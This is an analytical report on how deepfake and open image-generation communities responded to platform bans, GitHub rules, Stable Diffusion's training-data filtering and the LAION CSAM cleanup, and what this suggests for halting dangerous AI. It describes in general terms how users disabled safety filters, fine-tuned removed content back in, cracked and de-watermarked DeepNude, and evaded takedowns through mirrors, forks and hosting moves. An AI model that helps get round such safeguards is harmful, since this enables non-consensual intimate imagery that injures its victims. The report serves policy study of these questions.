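# How deepfake and open image-generation communities responded to bans, filters and scandal, and what that predicts for halting dangerous AI

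## The tools, the communities and the question asked of them

A deepfake is a picture or video in which a neural network has replaced one person's face with another's or invented a realistic scene that never happened. The word dates from 2017, when members of a Reddit forum used face-swap software to put famous women into pornography. Reddit banned the forum in February 2018. Since 2022, when the image model Stable Diffusion came out as a free download, people have been able to produce a picture of almost anything from a written description. Both kinds of tool have ordinary uses in film, satire and art. People also use both to make non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), which means sexual or nude images of a real person made or shared without their consent. NCII made with software is called synthetic NCII, and it disproportionately depicts women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*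 (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes psychological, financial and reputational harm to victims, some of whom withdraw from online life for fear of more.

Websites, hosting companies, card processors and legislatures have spent more than eight years trying to stop deepfakes. Many of the people they have pressured belong to no organisation that could order them to stop. A government may one day want other groups without central leadership to stop building or sharing a more dangerous AI capability, and this is one of the few records of such groups under pressure. This report examines how they responded and how much of that response we should expect to see again.

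### How the two kinds of tool work

The original face-swap method uses an encoder, which compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds a picture from such a list. *Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which two people, A and B, share one encoder but have separate decoders. During training, the network sees many pictures of both people and learns to rebuild each person's face with that person's decoder. Because the encoder has to serve both faces, it learns to record what they have in common, such as pose and lighting, while each decoder learns what is particular to one face. To make the swap, the network passes a frame of B through the shared encoder and then through A's decoder. With E for the encoder, D_A for A's decoder and x_B for the frame of B, the result is D_A(E(x_B)), a picture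 of A's face with B's expression, angle and lighting.

A network trained this way works only for the two faces it was trained on. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (Dolhansky, Bitton and colleagues, 2020) describes a large collection of face swaps, made at Facebook with consenting, paid actors so that others could train detectors. Each pair took about a day to train on a single graphics processor. Training all of the more than 360,000 possible pairs in one group of 857 actors would have taken almost 1,000 processor-years, so the team matched people of similar appearance and trained 6,683 pairs across the whole collection. For a hobbyist who wanted one pair, a day on a consumer graphics card was no great obstacle. Li and colleagues recount that later methods did not need new training for every pair.

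A text-to-image diffusion model makes pictures by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to a picture in small steps until only noise is left, and a network learns to estimate that noise so the process can be reversed. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by a numerical encoding of the user's text. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the final image mathematically as a sample from the distribution of images given that text. Stable Diffusion runs this process on a compressed version of the image and expands it to full size at the end, which greatly reduces the computing required. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that training a powerful diffusion model directly on pixels often took hundreds of processor-days,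 and that running one also required a lot of computing.

The two methods give a would-be regulator different targets. Someone with an early face-swap program, a graphics card and enough footage had everything they needed at home, whereas making pictures with a diffusion model depends on a large general model that somebody else trained and paid for.

### Open weights, and why nobody can recall them

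A trained model is a file of numbers, known as its parameters or weights. A model has open weights if its developer publishes that file, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, distinguish this from open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. Their scale of release starts with models that outsiders cannot use at all, followed by models that people can reach only through an app or a programming interface, and then models whose weights anyone can download. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can change it for every user at once or close an account, but neither is possible when people run downloaded copies on their own computers.

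A base model is a large general model, usually made by a company or laboratory, that others build on. Fine-tuning means training it further on a smaller set of data to change what it produces. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adapts an image model to one style, subject or person. Making one takes less computing power than fine-tuning the whole model, and it does nothing without a base model. A safety filter blocks or blanks sexual or otherwise forbidden output. It runs on the company's machines when a company hosts the model, but in an open release it is part of what the user downloads. Bengio and colleagues list deleting this code among the ways people strip safeguards from open models, along with retraining that undoes the developer's safety training.

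Most of the sharing takes place on hubs, sites where many people exchange code or models. In *Moderating model marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2024) treat models uploaded by outside users as the defining feature of the hubs they study. Three hubs appear throughout the record: GitHub, launched in 2008 for all kinds of software; Hugging Face, which held more than 300,000 model repositories by August 2023; and Civitai, which specialises in image models. A fork is an independently maintained copy of a software project, often with changed rules or features. Forking is a standard function on GitHub. A mirror is an unchanged copy of a file or project at another address.

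To recall a published file, a developer would need to know everyone who holds a copy and have some power over each of them, and a download gives the developer neither. The copy runs without any connection to the developer, who therefore can't switch it off, and a holder who ignores an update keeps the old version. Hubs can still take a model down. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but add that a motivated person can still get the file if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere. They give no numbers for either claim, and whether a takedown achieves much depends on how many casual misusers there are.

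### Six groups under one name

News reports tend to speak loosely of "the deepfake community", and laws can be just as imprecise. Ding and colleagues object that several American states have criminalized creating synthetic NCII but don't specify who counts as the creator in the chain from training data to finished picture. Of the 63 state laws they read, only five explicitly address the makers or operators of technology. The great majority target individuals who create, solicit or pass on images. Ding and colleagues divide the field into eleven categories of technology, but to work out who can stop what, it helps to sort people and firms instead, and six groups seem to be enough.

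Software maintainers write and repair the face-swap programs and the interfaces people use to run image models. They are often volunteers working in a public repository. A handful of them decide what goes into the main copy, so in the short run a project has something like central management. But anyone can fork the project, and the maintainers then have authority only over people who keep using their version, so they count as decentralized despite that short-run control.

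Model trainers fall into two distinct groups. The makers of base models are mostly companies or laboratories with staff, investors and an address where a court can send a letter. Only the people who fine-tune those models or train LoRAs are decentralized, since most are individuals and nobody directs them.

Centralized firms operate the hubs. Gorwa and Veale describe Hugging Face as a potential chokepoint, a service that many participants depend on and that an outsider could therefore use to reach them. Their survey of hubs also lists a peer-to-peer system for exchanging models, with no known jurisdiction and no content policy. People can therefore share models without a hub, though presumably with more trouble and fewer visitors.

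Hobbyists with lawful uses are scattered and probably the least organised group. They make parody, visual effects and digital avatars. Some professional work that relies on the same free software also loosely belongs here. For example, *Practical Digital Disguises* (2022) used a popular open-source face-swap program to protect the privacy of patients in video. These users lose something whenever a tool disappears, and their lawful uses support the argument that tools should stay up whatever others do with them. Gorwa and Veale quote one user who objected that "a model is a tool" when Hugging Face blocked a language model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board.

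Makers of synthetic NCII use much of the same software as the hobbyists, so download counts don't distinguish the two groups. The NCII makers also have no central organization, but they gather on platforms that have owners. They teach one another in forums and chat groups that Ding and colleagues describe as large, with up to 100,000 members, and "highly mobile" between platforms.

Commercial nudify services are businesses, not part of a leaderless movement. Their apps turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, and the customer needs no skill. The operators may hide their names, but they need web hosting, advertising and a way to take payment, and other companies can close those accounts. In an audit by the publication Indicator, which Ding and colleagues cite, Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of 85 such sites. It is unclear how much the services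 depend on a leaderless movement. Ding and colleagues know of no study of which models the services run on, so nobody can say with confidence whether pressure on open models would affect them.

### Five responses to pressure

Nearly everything these groups did when somebody told them to stop falls under one of five headings.

- Quit: a participant stops and does not start again elsewhere.
- Comply: a participant stays active but does what the demand asks, for instance by deleting a file or a feature.
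- Set own rules: a group writes limits of its own, which may go further than the demand or stop well short of it.
- Move: the activity continues on another site, with another host or in another country.
- Copy: somebody keeps the material available as a mirror or develops it further as a fork.

Copying differs from the other responses because anyone who has the file can do it, including a stranger whom no demand ever reached. Only the person under pressure can quit, comply or write rules for a project. A maintainer may therefore quit sincerely on the same day that other people continue the project. Judging a halt by the conduct of the people it addressed would miss that continuation.

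Responses also change over time, as two episodes from outside the image field show. In October 2020 the American recording industry's trade body demanded that GitHub remove a program for downloading online videos, and GitHub complied. After a public outcry and, it seems, legal advice that the program did not break the law on copy protection, GitHub restored it and set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar demands. The second episode concerns the hateful language model of 2022. According to Gorwa and Veale, Hugging Face then had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and the one-click features turned off. The staff later blocked access completely, and over the following year the company wrote and then rewrote a general policy. The pressure came largely from researchers who disapproved, and no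 court order was involved.

### Three measures of success

A halt can end an activity, reduce it or delay it, and a measure that fails on one count may do well on another.

An activity has ended when nobody does it anywhere. This is very hard to establish but easy to disprove, since one surviving mirror with users is enough. Reduction means that fewer people take part, or that they produce less, across every place where the activity happens. A count at the banned site alone can't establish a reduction, because part of the fall there may be displacement (activity that has moved elsewhere), and only the rest is suppression (activity that has stopped). Delay means that a capability, or its wide use, arrives later than it would have without the halt. Measuring it requires an estimate of that earlier arrival date, which nobody can observe.

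The value of each depends on the harm. Every piece of synthetic NCII injures a particular person, so halving the amount spares many people even if the rest continues indefinitely. If a single holder of some capability could do harm on a vast scale, cutting the number of holders from a thousand to ten would lower the odds of disaster but still leave ten people able to cause one. Delay is most valuable when somebody uses the time, for example to pass a law or prepare a defence.

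### Stopping sharing and stopping building

"Stop" here can mean either to stop sharing something that exists, such as a program, a set of weights or a LoRA of a real person, or not to build something that does not exist yet.

A demand to stop sharing a model comes after its release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that because open release is permanent, a developer who cannot release a model safely must not release it at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the spread of risk as irreversible once weights are public. If they are right, such a demand can reduce the use of a published model, perhaps by a lot, but is unlikely to end it. A practical advantage is that outsiders can see whether a hub has taken a file down.

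When the demand is not to build a system, no file exists yet for strangers to copy. If the work needs expensive hardware, scarce data or a large team, a government can restrict those before anything gets out. But a group that abstains leaves little to inspect, and another group may build the system independently.

Fine-tuning falls between the two. Someone who trains a new LoRA is building something new, but cheaply and from a base model they already have. A ban on new LoRAs is formally a demand not to build, yet it meets most of the difficulties of a demand to stop sharing, because the base model, the expensive part, has already been released. How much work remains seems to matter, and so does whether the people who would do it need anything that someone else can withhold.

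Most of the pressure on deepfake and image-model communities has been to stop sharing, by removing a forum, a repository or a model. Attempts to prevent a capability from being developed are rarer, and mostly involve the makers of base models choosing what to leave out. A failed takedown is therefore good evidence about takedowns, but much weaker evidence about whether scattered groups could build an expensive new system despite a ban.

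## Case histories: face-swap software from 2017 to 2025

A case history can establish the order of events, the reasons people gave, and where some of them went afterwards. It is a poor guide to how much activity stopped, because a group that moves to a new site leaves dated posts and membership figures, while someone who loses interest after a ban leaves almost nothing for a reporter to find.

### The Reddit forum, 2018

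The forum r/deepfakes existed for about two months. According to Vice's *Reddit Just Shut Down the Deepfakes Subreddit* (2018), fans of a user called "deepfakes" created it after he had been posting face-swapped pornography in an older Reddit forum for doctored pictures of celebrities. By early February 2018 it had nearly 90,000 subscribers.

The first pressure came from the companies that hosted the chat and the videos. On 26 January, Discord closed a chat group that was spreading deepfakes, reportedly after Business Insider got in touch (Sophos News, 2018). Gfycat, the forum's preferred host for clips, began deleting them by the end of the month and told Vice that it found them "objectionable". Pornhub and Twitter had announced bans by 7 February, according to The Next Web's *Twitter, Pornhub and other platforms ban AI-generated celebrity porn* (2018). At around 1 p.m. Eastern time that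 day, Reddit rewrote its rule on involuntary pornography and removed the forum. It also removed forums where people had shared Photoshop fakes for years, but it left up several offshoots that excluded pornography.

Vice noted that Discord, Gfycat and Pornhub each took a position within hours of first hearing about the practice. No court appears to have ordered any of this, so a journalist's question may have been enough. Enforcement was laxer than the announcements suggested. Vice's *Gfycat's AI Solution for Fighting Deepfakes Isn't Working* later reported that some of the best-known celebrity deepfakes were still at their original addresses.

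The forum's own moderators had prohibited using the faces of people who were not celebrities, and on the morning of the ban they told members they would remove deepfakes of minors without warning and report whoever posted them. Sophos News called this too little, too late, because an easy-to-use face-swap app was already circulating and the moderators could control only posts on the forum. The rules also did not protect the famous women who were most of the forum's subjects.

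Most of the visible response to the bans was to move to other sites. When Gfycat began deleting clips, users advised one another to upload them elsewhere. On the day of Reddit's ban, Vice found deepfake makers already using new Discord channels and their own websites. One of those websites, MrDeepFakes, became the main successor. *Studying the Online Deepfake Community* (Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues, 2023) dates the oldest post on its forum to 15 February 2018, eight days after Reddit's ban.

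The group may have begun rebuilding before those eight days, so they may not show how fast it could rebuild from nothing. In a notice of a disciplinary hearing, the Ontario College of Pharmacists alleges that one of its members operated MrDeepFakes or posted to it from "in or about January 2018". The date is imprecise, but the allegation fits Vice's report that forum members were looking for new homes before Reddit acted against them. The earlier bans had given them nearly two weeks' notice.

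Far fewer people seem to have joined in the discussion after the bans. From January 2020 to August 2021 the MrDeepFakes forum averaged 724.5 posts a month, which Timmerman and colleagues put at about 9.5% of the Reddit forum's peak in January 2018. The drop cannot all be attributed to the bans, because the peak came amid heavy press coverage that would probably have faded anyway. The comparison also leaves out chat groups elsewhere and counts only posts, whereas MrDeepFakes existed mainly to host videos. Still, one member wrote in August 2018 that "the community lost a lot of its members" in the wave of bans, that another deepfake site had just closed, and that the scene might not survive a further blow.

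Timmerman and colleagues regard the episode as a warning against blanket bans. They argue that the Reddit ban removed technical help and pornography together, forcing both onto a site where novices learning to make deepfakes encountered a market for NCII. I think this is only partly right. Reddit had left open a forum for non-pornographic deepfakes, and Timmerman and colleagues acknowledge that much of the technical discussion on MrDeepFakes would have been acceptable there. People may have stayed away because they expected more bans. One member predicted that a Discord server for deepfakes would be taken down "even if it's SFW", meaning free of sexual content.

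### DeepNude, 2019

The second case is DeepNude, a desktop app that altered pictures of women to make them appear nude. Its premium version cost $50. The app launched in June 2019 and lasted about four days. Motherboard, Vice's technology site, reported on it, and a public outcry followed. Poynter (2019) reports that the developers announced on 27 June that they were ending it.

DeepNude's maker changed his reasoning within a day or so. In an email quoted in Motherboard's *Creator of DeepNude, App That Undresses Photos of Women, Takes It Offline* (2019), he argued that anyone could get the same result in Photoshop after a few hours of tutorials, and that somebody would eventually build such an app because the technology existed. By the time he withdrew it, he had decided he did not want to be that person because of the probability of misuse, though he predicted that copies would circulate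 anyway.

He had more control over the program than most people who publish software. According to The Register's *DeepNude's makers tried to deep-six their pervy AI app* (2019), the program did not include its trained model, but downloaded it after installation, as three files totaling 2.1 gigabytes, from a rented Amazon server. The developers shut off that server, along with new downloads and activations, so anyone who installed the bare program afterwards would have had no model to run. They also told users that sharing the software would break their terms. But early customers already had the model on their own disks, and the copies they passed around included it.

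By 2 July, five days after the withdrawal, The Register had found hundreds of people sharing cracked versions, some of which contained malware. A Discord server offering the program had more than 20,000 members. Volunteers had fixed bugs in the original and removed the watermark that labelled its output as fake, so the circulating version was in one respect worse than the one withdrawn. Other programmers were reconstructing the code, or studying how it worked and writing their own versions. Writing a new version was fairly feasible because the underlying method had been published by a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2017.

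Some of this work went onto GitHub. According to Slashdot's *GitHub Removed Open Source Versions of 'Deepfakes' Porn App DeepNude* (2019), news that GitHub had removed it came on 9 July, twelve days after the maker quit. GitHub relied on the "Sexually Obscene" section of its community guidelines, which told users not to post pornographic content and fit source code poorly. Thalen reported in *GitHub bans copies of ‘DeepNude’ app that undresses women in photos* that copies kept spreading elsewhere. On 16 July, Alptraum wrote in *The Scariest Thing About DeepNude Wasn’t the Software* (2019) that open-source copies had surfaced on GitHub "in recent days" despite the removal.

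The maker may not have quit completely. MobyGeek's *GitHub Bans Copies Of DeepNude, The App Used To Undresses Women* claims that the team uploaded the core algorithm to GitHub after the shutdown, and that GitHub removed that repository along with the others. This is a serious claim, and MobyGeek is a weak source for it. If the claim is true, the maker stopped selling the program but then helped other people continue it.

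DeepNude is evidence against the hope that persuading developers will be enough. Its developer changed his mind almost at once and had a working off switch, but after four days of sales, other people already had the files.

### The life and closure of MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes lasted for more than seven years. Researchers at Stanford and the University of California, San Diego, counted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos on the site in November 2023, according to NPR's *Major deepfake porn site shuts down* (2025). The videos depicted 3,800 people and had more than 1.5 billion views. The site purported to ban videos of private individuals, but the researchers documented hundreds of cases. The bans of 2018 did not prevent a large audience from forming, whatever their effect on the number of people discussing deepfakes.

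News reports called MrDeepFakes the biggest site of its kind, which is true only among sites that specialised in deepfakes. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) compared its 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts with the relevant sections of two unnamed general pornography sites, which had 12,151 and 10,160 contributors. The comparison is rough because one of those two totals includes all posts tagged as showing celebrities, some of which are not fakes. Still, much of the supply was probably on other sites before MrDeepFakes closed.

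The group escaped Reddit's rules by moving to its own site, but it then had the ordinary needs of a business. Timmerman and colleagues quote a user who traced the site's address to DDoS-Guard, a company that protects websites from floods of hostile traffic. Some internet providers blocked the site in 2021. After hours on the phone with his provider, one member decided to budget for a VPN (a service that routes traffic through another network) each month. Members paid through donations, private commissions and tokens that they exchanged for downloads. The site also paid video creators in cryptocurrency, according to CBC reporting summarised in Patriquin (2025), *Ontario pharmacist is behind notorious AI-generated porn site*. Using cryptocurrency would have weakened any pressure applied through card companies. Ding and colleagues describe 47 state attorneys general trying that approach in 2025,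 when they wrote to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others asking them to cut off sellers of synthetic NCII.

On Monday 5 May 2025, visitors to Mr. Deepfakes found a notice in place of its videos and forums. In the notice, which 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet* reproduces, the operators wrote that a "critical service provider" had permanently ended service, that data loss had made it impossible to continue, and that they would not relaunch. They did not name the provider or give its reasons.

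Pressure from lawmakers and journalists had also been growing. On 28 April the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, a federal ban on publishing real or synthetic NCII, and the president had indicated he would sign it. Journalists were investigating who was behind the site, and Der Spiegel said in January that it had identified a 36-year-old man in Toronto. On 7 May, two days after the closure, CBC's *Canadian pharmacist's double life* (2025) and its companion pieces named a man, following a joint investigation by CBC, Bellingcat and two Danish outlets. Bellingcat (2025) argued that the closure seemed related to the investigation because it came soon after reporters had approached him for comment.

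Bellingcat has an interest in that explanation. The timing is suggestive, but it fits the new law just as well, and a nervous provider could have been reacting to both. Losing a provider might not have been fatal on its own, since a site with a full backup can look for another host. If the notice was accurate, the missing data forced the site to close when it might otherwise have moved. If the notice was a cover story, the operators quit because somebody had found them. For someone planning a halt, pressure on a supplier and exposure of an individual are quite different mechanisms, and the public record doesn't show which one closed the site.

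Many members moved elsewhere after the operators quit. Ars Technica (2025), citing 404 Media, reported that same week that many had already connected on Telegram, a messaging service where people also trade synthetic NCII. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sustained fall in activity on the three other sites they followed.

Authorities have since begun to take sites down themselves. In June 2026, American agencies used the Take It Down Act to seize two deepfake domains, and French police made an arrest in Nice (National Law Review, *Deepfake Site Taken Down by DOJ + DHS*, 2026). In September, the Manhattan District Attorney's Office announced the seizure of a dozen more domains under a court order (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether the operators or their users will regroup.

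### GitHub and the face-swap maintainers

The software discussed on MrDeepFakes was publicly available on GitHub. The best-known program, DeepFaceLab, is a general face-swap tool, and its project page linked to the MrDeepFakes forum for help. Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links to the site on that page. They also sampled thirty YouTube tutorials on making deepfakes, and more than half linked to DeepFaceLab or its sister program for live video. A beginner with innocent intentions could get from a tutorial to a site full of NCII in two clicks.

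GitHub proposed a rule for deepfake tools on 18 April 2024, nearly five years after it had removed the DeepNude copies. *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) would ban any project that was designed for making NCII or disinformation with synthetic media, or that encouraged or even suggested that use. The company cited the year's elections, several high-profile cases of synthetic NCII, and the bills those cases had prompted. It modelled the rule on its malware policy, under which it removes actively harmful projects but lets security researchers share code that could also do damage. Users had until 20 May to comment.

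Many of the comments on GitHub's *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools* were hostile. The sharpest objection was that the rule would either ban Stable Diffusion, which people commonly use to make deepfakes, or exempt it and achieve little. GitHub's staff chose the exemption. They said that general-purpose tools could stay, as could code for removing a model's restrictions if people shared it for research. Moderators would consider a project's context and how its makers described its intended use. Another commenter pointed out that makers can simply market a tool as something else. The staff claimed only that the rule would significantly limit the availability of tools "configured for harm to a mass audience", which by the measures set out earlier is a claim to reduce misuse, not to end it.

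DeepFaceLab's maintainer then said in the discussion that GitHub would remove his repository in three days. A staff member replied that GitHub had contacted him in a spirit of cooperation, wanted the project to stay public with a few changes, and could allow more time. The changes concerned links to MrDeepFakes, which the maintainer said GitHub's support team had told him to delete. He protested that the links led only to the forum and that GitHub might remove the project under some new policy a year later anyway. He also said that he had spent several years on an improved face-replacement method, which he had meant to publish but would now give only to "VIP customers".

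Ars Technica reported in May 2025 that the repository had been read-only since November 2024 but that anyone could still copy it. Its survival is consistent with the maintainer having complied, but doesn't prove that he did, and nothing links the November freeze to the dispute. Whether the private version exists is also unknown. If it does, GitHub's rule may have cut a route from the software to an NCII site, but it left the old program as available as before and moved new development out of sight. The maintainer presented secrecy as a loss to the researchers who build deepfake detectors. Secrecy would also keep the improvement from most of the people who might misuse it, which would help a halt as long as the customers don't pass it on.

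### How quickly each group responded

| Case | Pressure | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/deepfakes, February 2018 | Bans by Reddit and at least four other services | Members moved | New channels the same day; first post on the MrDeepFakes forum after 8 days |
| DeepNude, June 2019 | Press report and public outcry | Maker quit; strangers copied and altered the program | Maker quit about 4 days after launch; copies widespread within 5 more |
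| DeepNude copies, July 2019 | Removal by GitHub | Others posted copies again | About a week |
| DeepFaceLab, 2024 | GitHub's new rule on synthetic media | Maintainer protested, perhaps complied, and said he would keep new work private | Weeks |
| MrDeepFakes, May 2025 | Loss of a provider, possibly because of press exposure or a pending law | Operators quit; many members moved | Many members on Telegram within days |

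These delays are short partly because of how cases get into the table. A delay can be measured only if the group re-formed, so an average would leave out every group that never did. The deepfake site that closed by August 2018, for example, is known only from one member's complaint on a rival forum. Reporters also follow large communities, which have the most people able to rebuild, and don't cover a maintainer who quietly deletes a feature at GitHub's request. There is also some error in the opposite direction, because outsiders may think that people who moved to private chat groups have stopped.

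## Case histories: Stable Diffusion and the sites that share its variants

Unlike the early face-swap hobbyists, people who make pictures with Stable Diffusion depend on somebody else's base model, and many get their add-ons from a hub. Critics therefore had more targets for pressure: the company that released the model, the organisation that compiled its training data, the hubs, and the firms that supply the hubs with computing power or process their card payments.

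### A filter that users could remove

When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, the download included a safety filter that checked each finished picture. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says the filter was meant to remove pictures the user might not want, and that its settings "can be readily adjusted". Such a filter does little to stop someone who wants sexual pictures, and according to ActuIA, users could turn it off altogether. ActuIA adds that the model had leaked before its release, and that people on the message board 4chan were already making nude images with it.

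Stability AI also attached a licence that made each user responsible for using the model ethically and legally. It allowed users to redistribute the model from the start, as long as they passed on the licence too. This mattered two years later, when another company withdrew one of the versions.

### Version 2.0 and the backlash

In November 2022 Stability AI shifted its main safeguard from filtering finished pictures to filtering the training data. A model trained on few nude pictures is less able to produce them. Users can't add that ability by changing a setting, although they can by training the model further.

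The data came from LAION-5B, the non-profit LAION's index of more than 5.8 billion links to captioned pictures on the web. According to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release*, the company took a subset of pictures chosen for their looks and removed adult content with LAION's own detector. The detector gives each picture a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that it is unsafe. Microsoft's model card for version 2.1 gives the cut-off as 0.1 and labels it "conservative". Version 2.0 presumably used the same cut-off, since Stability AI made 2.1 by training 2.0 further with a looser one. When LAION later cleaned its own index, it judged by eye that a cut-off of 0.45 would remove most of the sexual material, so at 0.1 Stability AI must also have removed many ordinary pictures of people.

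Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, defended the change as protection against child abuse, because a model that can draw both children and sexual scenes can combine them. "You can't have children and NSFW content in an open model", he wrote in a message quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. (NSFW, "not safe for work", is the usual label for sexual material.) He said no critic had given him a comprehensible reason to publish a model with both.

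Whiddington reported in *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* that many users called it censorship. They were objecting to several changes at once. Fortune (2022) noted that version 2.0 also made it harder to produce pictures of celebrities or imitate named artists. Mostaque said those losses were not deliberate. The company had replaced the component that turns a user's words into numbers, and the new one had been trained on data with far fewer celebrities and artists. This side effect may have protected famous women, the main subjects of early synthetic NCII, as much as the filter did.

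Stability AI partly gave way on 7 December. In *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022), the company conceded that the filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made it harder for users to get good pictures of people. "We listened to our users and adjusted the filters", it wrote. The adjusted filter still removed adult content but wrongly removed fewer other images.

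Stability AI could hold firm partly because it expected users to put the nudity back themselves. Mostaque told critics that they could fine-tune the model on sexual material, and compared it to a pizza base on which people put their own toppings. He also explained that it is much easier to add something to a trained model than to remove it. DreamBooth, a common fine-tuning method, needs only five to ten pictures of a subject, according to the card on Microsoft's site. Creative Bloq quoted a user who told others not to panic, because somebody would soon make a version that could undress celebrities. Technical tests are needed to measure how well a model trained on filtered data resists this kind of retraining.

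The Decoder reported that a group called Unstable Diffusion planned to break away from the official model and raise money on Kickstarter for models without restrictions. One of its moderators argued that nobody restricts what an artist's brush can draw. A hobbyist can add one subject to a model at home, but a group that wants to replace the base model needs much more computing, and therefore donors. If it raises the money through a crowdfunding site, it has to follow the rules of that site and its payment processor.

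Other users kept version 1.5, which had come out before the change. No reliable count of users by version seems to exist, and the best evidence is indirect. In December 2023, a year after the filtered release, researchers at Stanford still identified 1.5 as the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery", as quoted in ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. They attributed its popularity to dissatisfaction with the more heavily filtered versions. Filtering a new version restrains only those who want that version, and 2.0 gave people who cared about human figures little reason to switch. Had it been far better at drawing people, anyone who stayed with 1.5 would at least have had to accept worse images.

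### Child abuse material in the training data

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) and his Stanford team searched the training dataset LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) without looking at the pictures. They mainly compared the images' digital fingerprints, known as hashes, with child-protection organisations' databases of known abuse images. They also searched for similar pictures and had outside organisations verify the new candidates.

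The Stanford group found many hundreds of known images. LAION later put the figure at 1,008 links, or 0.000017% of the index. Fortune (2023) reported that the group believed the images, despite their small share, were probably helping models produce harmful output. Some victims appeared repeatedly, and the group thought that using their pictures at all harmed them further.

LAION took its datasets down on 19 December 2023, the day before the report was published. LAION (2023) called the removal temporary and said it was acting "in an abundance of caution". It also urged everyone who had a copy to delete it or remove the suspect links. It complained that it had learned of the findings from a Bloomberg reporter only a day before the report came out, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The complaint is reasonable, because security researchers normally warn the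 affected organisation first. But 404 Media found public chats in which LAION's leaders had already discussed that their data might contain abuse images.

LAION at first hoped to finish its review in the second half of January, according to The Decoder, but it took until 30 August 2024. LAION (2024) describes checking the index against more than 16 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, along with others from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links. That is an upper limit on the number leading to known abuse images, because many of the links were probably dead by then. The cleaned index has 5.5 billion entries, and researchers must state their affiliation before downloading it.

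LAION also gave people who held the old index a way to clean their copies, by comparing them with the new index and deleting any entries missing from it. The comparison doesn't reveal which few links led to abuse images, because LAION removed tens of millions of harmless entries at the same time.

LAION complied about as fully as anyone could ask. It had a reputation to protect, expert partners, and lists of exactly what to delete. But it could clean only its own copy of the dataset. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* points out that it is difficult to stop an open dataset from spreading when no central authority hosts the data. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary precautions. Cleaning the index also didn't change the models already trained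 on it. Thiel praised LAION's improvements and said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" from distribution.

### The withdrawal of version 1.5

Runway, a New York company that had helped develop Stable Diffusion, put version 1.5 on Hugging Face. Stability AI had not published it. Somebody asked for its removal, apparently because of a dispute between the two companies. In the discussion *Report : Legal issue(s)*, Hugging Face said that it did not know what agreement the companies had, flagged the page as having disputed rights, and asked both to explain themselves in public. The page stayed up. Several organisations were behind the model, so a promise from any one of them would not have settled whether it remained available.

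Runway removed the page on 29 August 2024, a day before LAION published its cleaned index. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC News that he had asked Runway a few days earlier why the model was still available. French authorities had charged Telegram's founder that week over material on his service, which Harris took as a warning to founders across the industry. Runway may have planned the removal anyway, but the timing suggests that Harris's question at least hurried it.

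Exact copies soon replaced the page on the same hub. The contents of the best-known copy are labelled "legacy deprecated" models, and its files date from 6 and 7 September, just over a week after the removal. The original licence allowed this redistribution. In 2025 aki0327, in *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, mistook the missing page for a problem with accepting the licence, and a reply on the forum recommended a repository with the same content. Other copies were still up in the summer of 2026, including Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*.

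The main copy was downloaded often. Hugging Face showed a figure of 3.77 million beside it in April 2025 and 2.36 million in November. The site does not label the figure there, but it is probably downloads over a recent period, since a running total could not fall. It is not a count of people, because one program may download the same model many times, and Gorwa and Veale were unsure in 2023 what the site's download figures counted. The drop of more than a third probably has more to do with the model's age than with Runway's decision. One of the people who re-uploaded the model describes it as several generations out of date.

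Runway's withdrawal is thus a weak test of what a hub could achieve, because Runway removed one page, two years after the model came out, and Hugging Face left the copies up. A hub can find exact copies by comparing hashes, much as LAION found links. Deleting them all might at least have deterred beginners following an old tutorial.

### What hubs can do with rules and licences

Hugging Face had little guidance on when to delete such a model. Gorwa and Veale distinguish three grounds on which a hub might act: what a model's maker intended, what people have done with it, and what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to judge, because moderators can read the title and description. For the other two, they have to monitor how people use the model or predict how people could use it. A general model such as version 1.5 looks harmless if judged by intention, while a LoRA of a named actress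 in pornographic poses doesn't. A maker can evade this test, like GitHub's rule on deepfake tools, by writing a bland description.

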